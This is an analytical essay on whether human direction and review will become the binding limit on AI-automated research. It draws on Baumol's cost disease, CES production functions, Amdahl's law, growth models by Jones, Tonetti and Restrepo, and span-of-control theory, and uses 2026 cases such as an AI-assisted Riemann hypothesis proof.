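# Human direction and review as the limit on research done by AI

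## The claim that people will limit research by AI

An automated researcher is an AI agent, or a group of them, that carries out research tasks with little human help. Such agents became cheap and numerous in 2026. Some economists, mathematicians and AI developers now argue that the scarce input in research will be the people who choose its questions and judge its results. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) make the strongest version of this claim in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They argue that economic growth is now limited by "human verification bandwidth", the human capacity to validate what machines produce and take responsibility for it, rather than by a shortage of intelligence.

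The idea is much older than AI agents. Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, wrote in 1971 that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", in a passage that Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload Thoughts from Herb Simon* (2015) reprints. Information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so the burden falls mostly on them rather than on whoever produced it. Simon concluded that a new computer or department relieves the rest of an organisation only if it absorbs more information than it puts out. By this test, an automated researcher worsens the shortage of attention if it adds fifty manuscripts to a field's reading, but eases it if it reads those fifty and passes on the two worth having.

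In mathematics, AI agents already produce more than people can read. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) calls the release industrial pollution. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) counts about three famous open problems solved each year from 2015 to 2025, all without AI, and 13 in 2026, all with AI, including a candidate theory of quantum gravity.

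Elsewhere the record is less even but improving fast. On Terminal-Bench Science, a set of 70 tasks from real research workflows, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 65% and the older Claude Opus 4.8 scores 10%, according to Gusev and Bernal Neira's *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026). Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes a search by Gary Peltz of Stanford for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. Peltz picked two candidates and the company's Co-Scientist agent picked three. In live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, but two of the agent's did.

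### One result, from question to acceptance

The argument depends on distinguishing four kinds of work in research. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed, went through three of them in the autumn of 2026 and has yet to go through the fourth.

*Direction* means choosing questions, setting priorities, and deciding what to continue or stop. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, chose the problem and steered the search towards a strategy that had looked promising in a simpler setting. *Execution* means producing results by searching the literature, coding, running experiments, deriving, and writing up. Anthropic's model Claude did a large part of the execution, and near the end it moved well ahead of Alpöge. The work took about six weeks from the first pieces of the argument to the announcement on 20 November. The proof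 is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every logical step.

*Review* means judging whether a result is correct, new and important enough to rely on. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that four machine checks of the proof finished without error one day after the announcement. One of them used a second checking program that other people had written independently. Rubinstein also explains why the formal statements match what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, which Lean cannot check. Nobody had to spend time judging novelty or importance because the problem was already famous. This made the proof unusually easy to review compared with an ordinary result.

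*Approval* is the act by which a person or institution accepts responsibility for using a result or taking a step. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution, but considers one only after it has been published in a recognised outlet, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians generally accept it. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) welcomes the formally verified proof and predicts that reaching "rigorous human understanding" of it will be arduous. That work has barely begun. Rubinstein's guide for human readers had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still rested on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. A number theorist who wants to build on the theorem need not wait for the institute, and can approve it for that use themselves.

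### Complements and binding inputs

A removal firm with ten vans and four drivers can send out four vans. A fifth driver would add a quarter to the day's work, but an eleventh van would add almost nothing. Drivers are therefore the firm's *binding input*, meaning that more drivers would raise output now, while more of the other inputs would add little. Vans and drivers are also *complements*, meaning that each becomes more valuable as the other grows more plentiful, so each extra van makes the next driver worth a little more to the firm.

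The word "almost" matters because, with spare vans, the loaders can fill one while a driver is out with another, so each driver gets through more jobs. Extra vans can replace drivers only to that extent, at least until the firm buys vans that drive themselves. Similarly, much of the disagreement about research by AI is about how far extra execution can make up for scarce human judgement, and whether AI can supply the judgement too.

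Economists also use a stricter definition of a bottleneck for the long run. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adopts the economist Pascual Restrepo's definition, under which a task is a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when either the amount of the task or the value of one more unit of it also grows without limit. Human review could therefore be a bottleneck in this sense while research kept growing, with each hour of review worth more than the last.

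### The argument in four premises

Put as exactly as its various proponents allow, the argument runs:

1. A usable result needs direction and review as well as execution.
2. More execution cannot make up for missing direction or review.
3. Human capacity for direction and review grows far more slowly than AI execution.
4. AI cannot take these functions over, or will not be allowed to.

Conclusion: people become the binding input in research.

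Premise 1, the safest of the four, is about the need for direction and review, and leaves open whether people or machines provide them. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that each of us has 100 million times more transistors on the desk than people had in the 1970s, but is not 100 million times more productive. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but someone must decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. DeMillo and Lipton emphasise review, arguing that mathematicians come to believe a theorem only after they have read it, criticised it and absorbed it into their own work. A body of research that no person or machine had steered or checked would refute the premise if it proved as useful as ordinary work, but no such case is known. Even AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that improves algorithms unattended, needs a problem and a scoring rule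 before it can start.

Premise 2 is already false in its strict form, at least in mathematics. Writing a proof in Lean takes additional execution, but it means a human referee doesn't have to read the proof line by line. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) credits formal languages such as Lean with greatly reducing the effort of validation. Execution can also reduce how much people have to read. Five days after Alpöge's announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. More execution might also replace some direction, if agents become so cheap that a laboratory can pursue every plausible question instead of choosing among them.

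It is much less clear how far this applies outside mathematics. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) cites evaluations in which polished papers concealed failures that showed up only in the code and logs. More papers of that kind would give reviewers more code and logs to check. To refute premise 2 generally, someone would need to show that, in an experimental or applied field, extra machine work reduces the human time per accepted result and keeps reducing it as output grows.

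Premise 3 is supported by a long historical record. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use data on key sectors of the American economy to estimate that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. A gap of that size doubles the machines' relative productivity about every 24 years. The present gap looks far wider. Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that the price of a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of five to ten each year, and universities cannot expand the supply of trained reviewers that fast. Human capacity might even shrink. Catalini and colleagues argue that people become expert reviewers by first doing routine work, which agents are now taking over. This is a reasonable theoretical prediction, but they do not measure it. The premise would fail if reviewers with better tools got through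 results as fast as agents produced them, but the tools would then be doing most of the reviewing, and the dispute would be about premise 4.

Premise 4 joins two claims with an "or", and they need different evidence. The claim that AI *cannot* take over would be refuted if AI reviewers caught errors at least as reliably as experts do, in work whose errors were already known, and if the questions AI chose were as fruitful as those good scientists choose. Catalini and colleagues doubt that AI can review this reliably, because an AI that checks another AI may share its blind spots and so create false confidence. On direction, however, they expect agents to take over much of the judgement that earlier economic models reserved for people. Jones still counts choosing hypotheses as a human task. So those who expect people to be the limit disagree about which human function will stay scarce.

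Gusev and Bernal Neira first built tools that kept them in charge of directing the agents and checking their work, but found that their involvement mostly made the agents stop and wait. When they withdrew and let the agents choose problems and review one another's work, output rose so sharply that they now have months of reading to do. People plainly limited the research while they took part. It is harder to say whether the agents replaced them, because Gusev and Bernal Neira have found no major error in the work they have checked but have not checked most of it.

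The claim that AI *will not be allowed* to take over depends on institutions. In its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Association for Human Mathematics objects that no human can reasonably claim to be responsible for the proof or to understand it, and calls for democratic oversight of AI companies. If journals, regulators and funders take that view, people will stay in the process however good AI review becomes, but these institutions may not take it. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects mathematicians to do new things with the ideas in OpenAI's 372 solutions if and when they understand them, and sees this as a reason to keep human understanding at the centre, unless people are happy to let AI understand and apply the ideas too. If institutions accepted results on AI review alone and came to no harm, that would refute this half of the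 premise.

Approval rules also limit research less than they may seem to. A signature takes a minute, and a firm can insure against a bad result that nobody has checked. The Clay Mathematics Institute's two-year wait delays a prize but does not take two years of anyone's work, and any number of results can wait at the same time. Approval rules limit the amount of research only when the person who signs must first review the work.

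### Three readings of the conclusion

"People become the binding input" can mean that people *slow* research. In that case, output grows faster than it did before AI, but much more slowly than execution does. Jones expects roughly this for the economy as a whole, with the large gains coming only after the vast majority of such "weak links" have been automated.

The claim can also mean that people *cap* research. Once everyone able to review is fully occupied, more agents add nothing that anyone can use. Catalini and colleagues write that society's verification bandwidth strictly caps the value of what agents produce. Doubling the number of agents without adding reviewers would distinguish a cap from a slowdown, because under a cap the number of accepted results would stay the same.

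On the mildest of the three readings, people only become the most expensive part of research. Execution costs next to nothing, so most of the budget goes on human hours, while the rate of results keeps growing. Economists call this rise in the cost share of activities that improve slowly the Baumol effect. High fees for expert reviewers would be weak evidence of a cap, because they fit all three readings.

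Growth theory does not establish which of them is right. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews models of an economy in which AI automates research. In a 2017 model by Aghion and colleagues, sectors that are hard to improve keep growth bounded. In Jones and Tonetti's model, labour holds growth back because it improves slowly. In a third model, from 2026, growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads across tasks fast enough. The outcome therefore depends largely on how soon machines can do the bottleneck tasks, which premise 4 discusses.

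All three readings depend on nothing else running out first, but in much of science something else does. Cell lines need time to grow and reactions take time to complete, so, as Google DeepMind concludes, "the lab sets the pace". A drug trial short of patients gains little from another reviewer. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* expects AI to accelerate disciplines at different rates, depending on how well each can remove its own obstacles to validation.

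Computing power can also limit research by AI. The usage caps on Gusev and Bernal Neira's subscriptions limited how quickly their agents produced candidate results. Even so, unread results piled up, and human review limited how many anyone could use.

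## How a slow-growing human input limits output

The second premise is that more execution cannot make up for missing direction or review. Economists studied this problem long before AI, in industries where one necessary part of the work improves much more slowly than the rest. Their models show when the slow part stops output from growing and when it only slows that growth. The result depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution, whose value most of the models have to assume.

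### Baumol's argument

The Baumol effect is named after William Baumol, an economist who used live music in the 1960s to explain why some services keep getting more expensive. A string quartet needs four players for as long as the piece lasts, however productive factories become. As factory wages rise, musicians' pay has to rise too, or fewer people would become musicians. Concerts therefore get more expensive relative to manufactured goods. If audiences still want them, music takes a growing share of spending and labour, and the growth of the whole economy slows towards the rate of its slowest-growing parts.

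Coey (2025) gives a very simple model of this limit. An economy uses labour to make houses and code, and people want exactly one unit of code with each house. Coders become more productive every year, but builders do not. At first, half the workers are in each trade. As coding gets faster, coders move into building, until almost everyone builds. The output of both goods doubles and then stops growing. Even if coders become a million times as productive, their progress can increase housing only by freeing the half of the workforce that started in coding to build houses.

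Spending on computers fits this pattern. In a talk the San Francisco Fed published in 2026 as *Benjamin F. Jones*, the innovation economist Benjamin Jones notes that a dollar buys about 10^17 times as many calculations as it did five decades ago. Restaurants work much as they did 50 years ago, yet people spend far more on eating out than on computers.

### Human direction and AI execution in one formula

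A standard production function makes the argument exact:

Y = [aH^r + (1 − a)E^r]^(1/r)

Here Y is the output of usable results, H is human direction and review, and E is execution. The weight a sets how much the human part matters at the start. The exponent r fixes the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − r) and measures how easily one input replaces the other. H, E and Y are measured in units that make each equal 1 before AI arrives. As an illustration, suppose a is 0.2, so direction and review account for a fifth of the cost of research, and H stays at 1 while agents multiply E.

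At an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1 and the formula becomes Y = 1/(0.2/H + 0.8/E). If H stays at 1, raising E from 1 to 10 raises Y from 1 to about 3.6, and raising E to 100 raises Y to about 4.8. Y stays below 5 however large E becomes. If each input is paid what one more unit of it would add, the human share of cost is 20% when E is 1, 71% when E is 10 and 96% when E is 100.

By that stage, human direction and review are clearly what limits output. Doubling them would raise output by 93%, while doubling execution again, from 100 to 200, would raise it by 2%.

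At an elasticity of 2, by contrast, the same increase in execution to E = 100 raises output to about 67 and reduces the human share of cost to about 2%. Output has no upper limit in this case. The table gives some values in between.

| Elasticity | Output at E = 10 | Output at E = 100 | Ceiling | Human share of cost at E = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | over 99% |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 | 96% |
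| 0.75 | 5.4 | 19 | 125 | 54% |
| 1 | 6.3 | 40 | none | 20% |
| 2 | 7.5 | 67 | none | 2% |

An elasticity below one puts a ceiling on research output, but the ceiling may be too high to matter. With an elasticity of 0.3, research could only double. At 0.75 it could grow 125-fold, and at 0.9 nearly two-million-fold, which would not be a limit in practice. Premise 2 therefore needs an elasticity well below one. People who cite the Baumol effect often argue as if any value below one were enough, and many of the arguments for the premise support only that weaker claim.

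The case with an elasticity of 0.5 has the same form as Amdahl's law, a rule about computers from 1967. If a program can split a share p of its work among N processors and must run the rest in sequence, its maximum speed-up is 1/((1 − p) + p/N). Setting p to 0.8 and replacing N with E gives the expression above. A program that takes 100 minutes on one processor, 20 of which cannot be split, will need at least 20 minutes however many processors it uses. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies the same law to people who work with AI agents, with the agents as the processors and human judgement as the part that cannot be split.

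### What moves the ceiling

Counting hours is the easiest way to apply Amdahl's law to research. Suppose a researcher works 2,000 hours a year and spends 100 hours on each project, 80 on execution and 20 on direction and review. The researcher completes 20 projects a year. If agents take over all the execution and the researcher only directs and reviews, the same 2,000 hours cover 100 projects. Throughput rises at most fivefold, however fast the agents are.

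If researchers whose work is automated cannot move into directing and reviewing research, output may not rise at all. For example, in a laboratory where a professor chooses and judges the projects and four postdocs do the experiments, agents that take over the experiments free the postdocs' time but not the professor's. The laboratory then produces more only if the postdocs can learn to choose and judge projects well and are allowed to do so.

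The human time per project can also change. Checking an agent's work, which is central to Catalini and colleagues' model, may take longer than checking a colleague's. If direction and review rise from 20 hours to 40, the researcher completes 50 projects, which is two and a half times the original number instead of five. If AI instead takes over 90% of the 20 hours, the researcher spends two hours on each project and can complete at most 1,000, or fifty times the original number. That would mean deciding on about four projects every working day, which may be more than one person can follow.

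In all these cases, once execution costs little, reducing its cost further has almost no effect on output, while a modest change in the human hours needed per project changes the maximum output substantially.

The fivefold limit here and the fivefold limit in the formula have different causes. The researcher gains by moving time from execution to judgement, and execution never replaces any judgement. In the formula, H stays at 1, so no one moves time to judgement. Output rises because extra execution makes up for some of the missing judgement, for instance when agents run so many further tests that a reviewer can decide sooner. If both happened, the gains would multiply and the limit would be 25-fold.

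### Weak links in models of growth

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones applied Baumol's argument to automation. In their model, production requires many tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between them is below one. People perform each task until it is automated, and capital performs it afterward. Automating more tasks raises capital's share of income. But accumulating more capital lowers that share, because the output of automated tasks becomes so cheap that a smaller share of spending goes to it.

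In one simulation, machines take over a constant fraction of the tasks still done by people each year. The automated share of tasks approaches 100%, but capital's share of income settles at about a third. People earn the other two thirds from the shrinking share of tasks they still do.

When the model is applied to the production of ideas, the effect of automation depends on whether it continues. If machines take over some research tasks and then stop, the flow of new ideas ends up proportional to the number of researchers. Automation then brings a one-off gain but doesn't change the long-run growth rate, except in the special case where each advance makes later ones much easier. If machines keep taking over tasks, a constant number of researchers concentrate on fewer and fewer of them, so the number of researchers per remaining task grows exponentially and speeds up growth. Research can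 therefore keep growing with a fixed human workforce, provided that the set of tasks only people can do keeps shrinking.

If no tasks still require people, growth can explode, although Aghion and colleagues see other possible limits. Good ideas may be getting harder to find, and AI would face the same difficulty. Physical laws also limit the efficiency of some essential processes, such as power generation.

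They also describe a less obvious way for a human step to hold back research. Suppose that each innovation takes one step by machines and then one by people. If the machines finish their step almost instantly, rivals replace every innovation soon after it appears. The human step then earns too little to be worth funding, and innovation tapers off. The argument depends on firms funding research for profit, so it applies less to universities. But it means that faster execution by machines could reduce the supply of human judgement as well as increase the demand for it.

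Jones and Tonetti call the slow tasks "weak links" and try to quantify them. In their model, each task can use capital or labour, and firms choose the cheaper. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3, based on estimates of how easily capital as a whole replaces labour, which mostly run from 0.3 to 0.7. Those estimates include the effect of firms automating further tasks, so the elasticity between the tasks themselves should be lower.

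Their history of American business shows how much growth has depended on automating tasks that people did. If the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, while machines and workers improved as they actually did, private business would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. When machines only improve at tasks they already do, the weak links soon limit output. This suggests that, for research, cheaper execution matters less than whether AI starts to direct and review the work.

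The same logic implies that even extremely productive AI could raise GDP by surprisingly little. Jones and Tonetti suppose that AI becomes infinitely productive at all cognitive work that people can do at a computer, about a third of GDP by their estimate. With an elasticity of 0.3, GDP would rise by less than a fifth. For the same thought experiment, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, cite a figure of 50% from Charles Jones's essay, which corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5. At 0.75, GDP would more than triple. Economists who agree about weak links could therefore still disagree more than tenfold about the gain from the same AI, depending on the elasticity they assume.

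For growth over time, Jones and Tonetti run two main simulations:

- If AI continues the historical pattern of private business, annual growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be without the acceleration.
- If every machine in the economy improves as fast as the computer industry's did, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes become infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks.

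In the first simulation, if people keep 3% of tasks permanently, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people are assumed to improve. If machines eventually take over every task, growth explodes. The two paths look the same for the next 75 years, so for most of this century it could be impossible to tell from growth figures whether human input will limit growth permanently or only slow it for a time.

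Jones and Tonetti call these numbers preliminary. For the historical part, they asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated in each decade, a measurement they describe as heroic. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, then for private business their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

A second limitation, more important here, is that the model does not represent choosing questions or judging results separately. In the simulations, new ideas come from spending on research in general, and research uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy. The model supports the claim that slow inputs can delay a boom for decades, but it cannot establish that human direction and review are such inputs.

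### Bottlenecks inside research

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models a laboratory or research programme that has a fixed budget, pays the going price for people and machines, and aims for the fastest progress it can buy. How much AI speeds up that progress depends on three things: the share of research tasks that AI can perform, how productive AI is at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks limit overall progress.

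About a third of spending on research and development in rich countries goes on things other than labour. Benjamin Jones calculates that, with an elasticity of 0.5, infinite productivity in everything bought with that third would make progress 2.25 times as fast. The two kinds of gain described above each contribute a factor of 1.5, one from removing the machine tasks as a constraint and the other from moving their budget to people. If AI does only half of the machine tasks, because the rest need microscopes, particle accelerators or buildings, progress would be only 1.44 times as fast.

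The second factor of 1.5 assumes that the laboratory can hire more researchers at the going wage. One laboratory can usually do this, but a whole field that suddenly needs many more good reviewers must first train them. In the short run, the gain for research as a whole would therefore be closer to 1.5 than to 2.25.

AI speeds up progress much more when it takes over human tasks. In the same model, an infinitely productive AI that also does a quarter of what researchers now do makes progress four times as fast. If it does 90% of their work, progress is 225 times as fast. A tenfold acceleration requires AI to take over about half of human research tasks, however well it does them. Jones expects the results to differ greatly between fields. He expects far larger gains in pure mathematics and software than in drug development or particle physics, where experiments take up much of the work.

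In the San Francisco Fed talk, he gives informal evidence for strong bottlenecks. Statistical software takes seconds to run a regression on a million observations that would take a lifetime by hand. Economists do not seem to understand the economy ten times as fast as a result, though he admits that such progress is hard to measure. The example is good evidence that calculation alone could not replace the rest of economics. It is weaker evidence about agents, because statistical software took over one task, whereas agents now also search the literature, write code and derive results.

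Some models of bottlenecks in science put no ceiling on output. Agrawal and colleagues divide research into generating questions, ideas and designs, and then testing them. They treat human judgement as indispensable for roughly the next ten years, and warn that a weak stage can hold back the rest. But their formula multiplies the productivities of the four stages, so a tenfold improvement in design raises output tenfold however slow the other stages are. Benjamin Jones instead takes a harmonic average. Both are reasonable ways to describe a chain of tasks, but they differ on whether a slow stage caps output, as premise 2 asserts.

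#### Liang's novel decisions

Liang starts with a single task, which consists of many decisions. Some are novel, meaning that the agent cannot reliably predict what the person wants. The person has to specify the novel decisions, inspect a fraction of all the agent's work, correct errors, and divide the work into pieces. The effort each of these takes grows in proportion to the number of decisions, so a task twice as large takes twice the human effort.

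Better agents reduce the human effort per decision, but total effort still grows in proportion to the number of decisions. In Liang's simulations, a task in which 30% of decisions are novel takes 0.84 units of human effort per decision with an ordinary agent, where one unit is the effort of specifying one novel decision. A more accurate agent that catches most of its own errors reduces this to 0.36. If 90% of scientific work is routine and people have to do the other 10% in sequence, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to tenfold. Liang notes that this is consistent with a forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI could compress a century of progress in biology into five to ten years.

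Liang says that proportional growth is an assumption of the model. Liang also predicts that human effort either grows in proportion to the task or stays constant, with nothing in between, but considers this the prediction most likely to be wrong. If one instruction settles many later decisions, effort can grow more slowly than the task. If an agent learns as it works, so that fewer and fewer of its decisions need a person, effort might grow only with the logarithm of the task's size. Where a machine can check the result, as with a proof in Lean, the human effort needed to verify it can stay constant.

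The model, in which human input limits output, has some practical support because errors add up over long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without error only 37% of the time, and one that gets each step right 95% of the time almost never does. Someone must therefore intervene at intervals, and more times on longer tasks. Liang also cites a 2025 trial in which AI made experienced programmers 19% slower, but the tools in that trial are long out of date.

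The model's main weakness is that it holds the novel share fixed. Novelty in Liang's sense depends on what the agent knows, so the novel share falls as agents improve. If the routine share of science rises from 90% to 99%, the ceiling rises from tenfold to a hundredfold. Liang's March 2026 description of AI as mediocre at pushing the frontier no longer holds in mathematics, as Pagel's count of famous problems solved with AI shows, and the share of work that needs a person is shrinking quickly.

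Liang also argues that each breakthrough builds on the last, so a thousand agents working in parallel cannot produce ten successive breakthroughs in the time it takes to produce one. This holds even if people aren't the ones doing the thinking, but it limits only the benefit of adding agents, not of making them faster. Liang accepts that an AI thinking 100 times as fast as a researcher could fit a year of such insights into a few days. People would then no longer set the pace, though each breakthrough would still have to wait for the one before it.

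Working in teams does not easily remove the limit either, because each person with agents produces more work that colleagues must fit together with their own. In one of Liang's examples, agents that multiply each person's output tenfold reduce the best team size from 100 people to 18 and cut the time to finish by only 45%. These figures follow from values that Liang chose for illustration, so the direction of the effect deserves more attention than its size.

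### Whether the bottleneck stays human

Restrepo (2025) makes the most direct objection to this argument in *We Won't be Missed*. He accepts that some work is a bottleneck but argues that people will not remain the limit on it. He assumes that AI can do every kind of work with enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit.

If only people did a bottleneck task, everything else would expand with computing power while the amount of this task done stayed the same, so each additional unit of it would become more valuable. Eventually it would be worth devoting computing power to the task, even if AI were very inefficient at it. AI therefore ends up doing all bottleneck work, possibly alongside people. Human effort then adds to what machines produce instead of multiplying it, and a researcher is worth the computing power needed to replace them.

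Restrepo applies this to science too. In his model, knowledge advances with computing power, whereas in older growth models the population of researchers limits how fast it advances. Growth is therefore sustained but not explosive, as long as computing power grows at a steady exponential rate.

Restrepo's reasoning is sound given the premises, and it explains why a human bottleneck tends not to last once it becomes very expensive. In the worked example, people end up with 96% of the cost of research, so anyone who could automate part of their work would earn a great deal. But the result describes where the economy ends up and gives little information about when. The only part that matters to someone running a laboratory in 2027 may be a period in Restrepo's own account of the transition when AI cannot yet do certain tasks and the people who can do them earn large temporary premiums.

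The first premise also leaves out work that rules reserve for people. When a regulator insists that a responsible person review a drug application before signing it, no amount of computing power can turn an AI into that person. Restrepo's argument that enough computing power can make up for the lack of a human touch, for example in a therapist, is plausible when the client can judge the result. It is a strong reply to the claim that AI *cannot* take over direction and review, but a weak one to the claim that institutions will not let it.

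Coey accepts the Baumol effect but objects to what people conclude from it, arguing that an economy could be transformed even if its measured growth fell to zero. Growth can stall in the statistics because code has become so cheap that it hardly counts in total spending, even though everyone has vastly more of it. Artificial light similarly brought enormous benefits that barely show up in GDP.

This is a fair warning against treating growth rates as a measure of well-being, but it gives less reason to expect large gains than it seems to. In the example with houses and code, people end up only twice as well off because they have no use for code without a house. Larger gains require goods that are useful on their own, as cheap light is. A thousand unreviewed cancer studies are of little use to a doctor who cannot tell which are right. The objection works better for results that users can test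 themselves, such as a faster sorting algorithm.

Coey's better point is that the elasticity of substitution can change, because people invent substitutes for whatever is scarce. Recordings came to meet much of the demand for live quartets, and Baumol conceded that the mass media had created close substitutes for live performance. Lean has done something similar for refereeing in mathematics. Each invention raises the elasticity or shrinks the human part, but the models above mostly hold both fixed.

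In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) criticises Jones and Tonetti's model for assuming that new ideas improve machines at every task according to a fixed pattern, whereas real firms would aim their efforts at the bottlenecks. Coey also suggests adding tasks that people and AI perform jointly, and digital workers, a kind of labour that investment can multiply.

Trying to remove a bottleneck does not guarantee success. Education and construction have been expensive for decades, and anyone who made them cheaper would have earned large rewards, yet neither has had an invention that did for it what the combine harvester did for farming. AI may do better where the bottleneck is cognitive, as direction and review largely are, and Benjamin Jones himself thinks that it could improve services that earlier machines could not. A digital worker who reviews as well as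 a person would remove the limit, but adding one to a growth model assumes that such a worker can exist, which is the question in premise 4. Coey grants that nobody should discard the existing model before someone has built a better one.

### Estimating the elasticity

None of these models is based on a measured elasticity between human direction and AI research labour. The closest estimate comes from a 2019 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones of how inputs combine in hundreds of scientific and technological fields. Jones reports that the elasticity was below one in every field, with a median of about 0.5. But the inputs that varied were people, so the estimate measures how far a strong researcher makes up for a weak one on the same project. That may be quite different from how far a thousand agents make up for a missing reviewer.

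A value near 0.5 is still a reasonable starting guess for experimental fields. It is probably too low for mathematics, because of formal proofs.

Research budgets could provide a better estimate of the elasticity. Jones and Tonetti observe that the share of American business income paid to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3% recently, even though computing power grew enormously. This is what we would expect if the elasticity were below one. In the worked example, a tenfold rise in execution takes output to 3.6 at an elasticity of 0.5 and to 7.5 at an elasticity of 2. Poor measures of research output could easily hide that difference. The human share of cost differs much more, at 71% in the first case and 7% in the second.

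A falling human share could mean either that cheap execution makes up for scarce human judgement or that AI has started to supply the judgement. An experiment could separate the two by giving similar groups of reviewers different numbers of agents, forbidding the agents to choose projects or judge results, and counting how many of each group's accepted results later hold up.

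## How many researchers one leader can direct

Human research groups provide a rough version of that experiment. A professor with three assistants and a professor with thirty have the same number of hours in a week, so comparing their results gives some idea of how much work one person's judgement can support. A leader's *span of control* is the number of workers or projects they can direct. People will soon limit research if each can direct only a handful of agents, but if each can direct thousands, today's research leaders could keep a very large number of agents usefully busy.

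### Why better workers widen the span

Economists have used the idea to explain why some firms are much larger than others. Lucas (1978), in *On the Size Distribution of Business Firms*, assumes that people differ in their talent for management, and works out who becomes a manager or an employee and how much labour and capital each manager gets. In his model, more talented managers run larger firms. Applied to research, the theory implies that the best directors should get the most agents, so a shortage of good direction might produce a few enormous groups instead of many equal ones.

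*Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (Garicano, 2000) explains that a manager's time goes to exceptional problems, because workers learn to solve the common ones and pass only the exceptional ones to a specialist. This arrangement makes sense when it is hard to find out in advance who can solve a given problem. For example, a doctoral student whose experiment fails will usually try the obvious remedies before asking the professor.

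Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, use a version of this model in which the span follows in one line. Each worker tackles one problem at a time and solves a share z of problems alone. Every other problem takes a fraction h of the leader's time, whether or not the leader turns out to know the answer. A team of n workers therefore uses n × h × (1 − z) of that time, and the leader is fully occupied when this reaches 1:

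n = 1/(h(1 − z))

If a problem takes a worker a month and h is 0.1, each question takes the leader two working days. Workers who solve 80% of their problems alone each use 2% of the leader's time, so the leader can direct 50 of them. Workers who solve 98% alone each use 0.2%, so the leader can direct 500. The leader answers ten questions a month in both cases, but can direct more workers in the second because each one asks less often.

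A wider span doesn't make the leader more important, however. Suppose the leader can solve 99% of all problems. The leader's help raises the number of problems solved from 40 to 49.5 with the 50 weaker workers, but only from 490 to 495 with the 500 stronger ones. In Ide and Talamàs's model, a person who directs AI agents earns exactly this increase, so the person's pay falls as the agents catch up.

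The effect of AI on a leader's span depends on how capable the agents are. When agents know about as much as ordinary workers, the most knowledgeable leaders end up with a narrower span, because the agents bring them more questions than the ablest human assistants they used to have. When agents know as much as people who used to lead, fewer people lead, but everyone who still does has a wider span. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) has a similar result under certain conditions, with the best span first narrowing and then widening as the automation of workers' tasks improves. So even if early agents need a lot of supervision, later ones may not.

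Ide and Talamàs assume that computing power is abundant and that human time is scarce whenever people and agents work together. Human time still does not cap output in their model, because agents without a person to help them work alone and solve the problems they can. Output is also higher when agents may work alone than when rules or technical limits restrict them to advising people. The model therefore implies that institutions would give up some output if they confined AI to an advisory role in research, as the second half of premise 4 supposes they might.

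Unsupervised agents can contribute so easily in the model because everyone can see whether a worker has solved a problem. A worker who fails asks for help. The problems come from outside the model, so nobody has to choose them. The formula therefore covers the time a leader spends answering questions, but not the time spent selecting projects or judging finished work.

### Group size and output in biology

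If leaders of large groups were running out of time, each extra member would add less to the group's output than the one before. Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker (2015), in *Research groups*, looked for this pattern among British biologists. They asked group leaders how many people were in their groups and counted each group's papers over the previous five years. The 398 leaders' groups averaged 7.3 people, including the leader, and the largest had 31.

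A group twice as large published only about 48% more papers, but that doesn't necessarily mean its leader was overstretched. A straight line fits the data as well as a curve does, and it gives about ten papers in five years for the leader and 1.9 for each further member. A leader with one assistant would therefore publish 12 papers, and a leader with 30 would publish 67. On that line, the thirtieth member adds as much as the first, and output per head falls only because the leader's own large contribution is spread over more people.

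Lucas's theory gives a reason to be cautious about this result. If better leaders attract more money and staff, the largest groups have the best leaders, whose skill could hide the difficulty of directing a large group. To rule this out, a funder would have to give extra staff to leaders chosen at random. The number of papers is also a crude measure. Larger groups produced more work, but it was hardly more influential. Group size explained only about 2% of the variation in the average standing of the journals where groups published, and its link with citations was nearly as weak.

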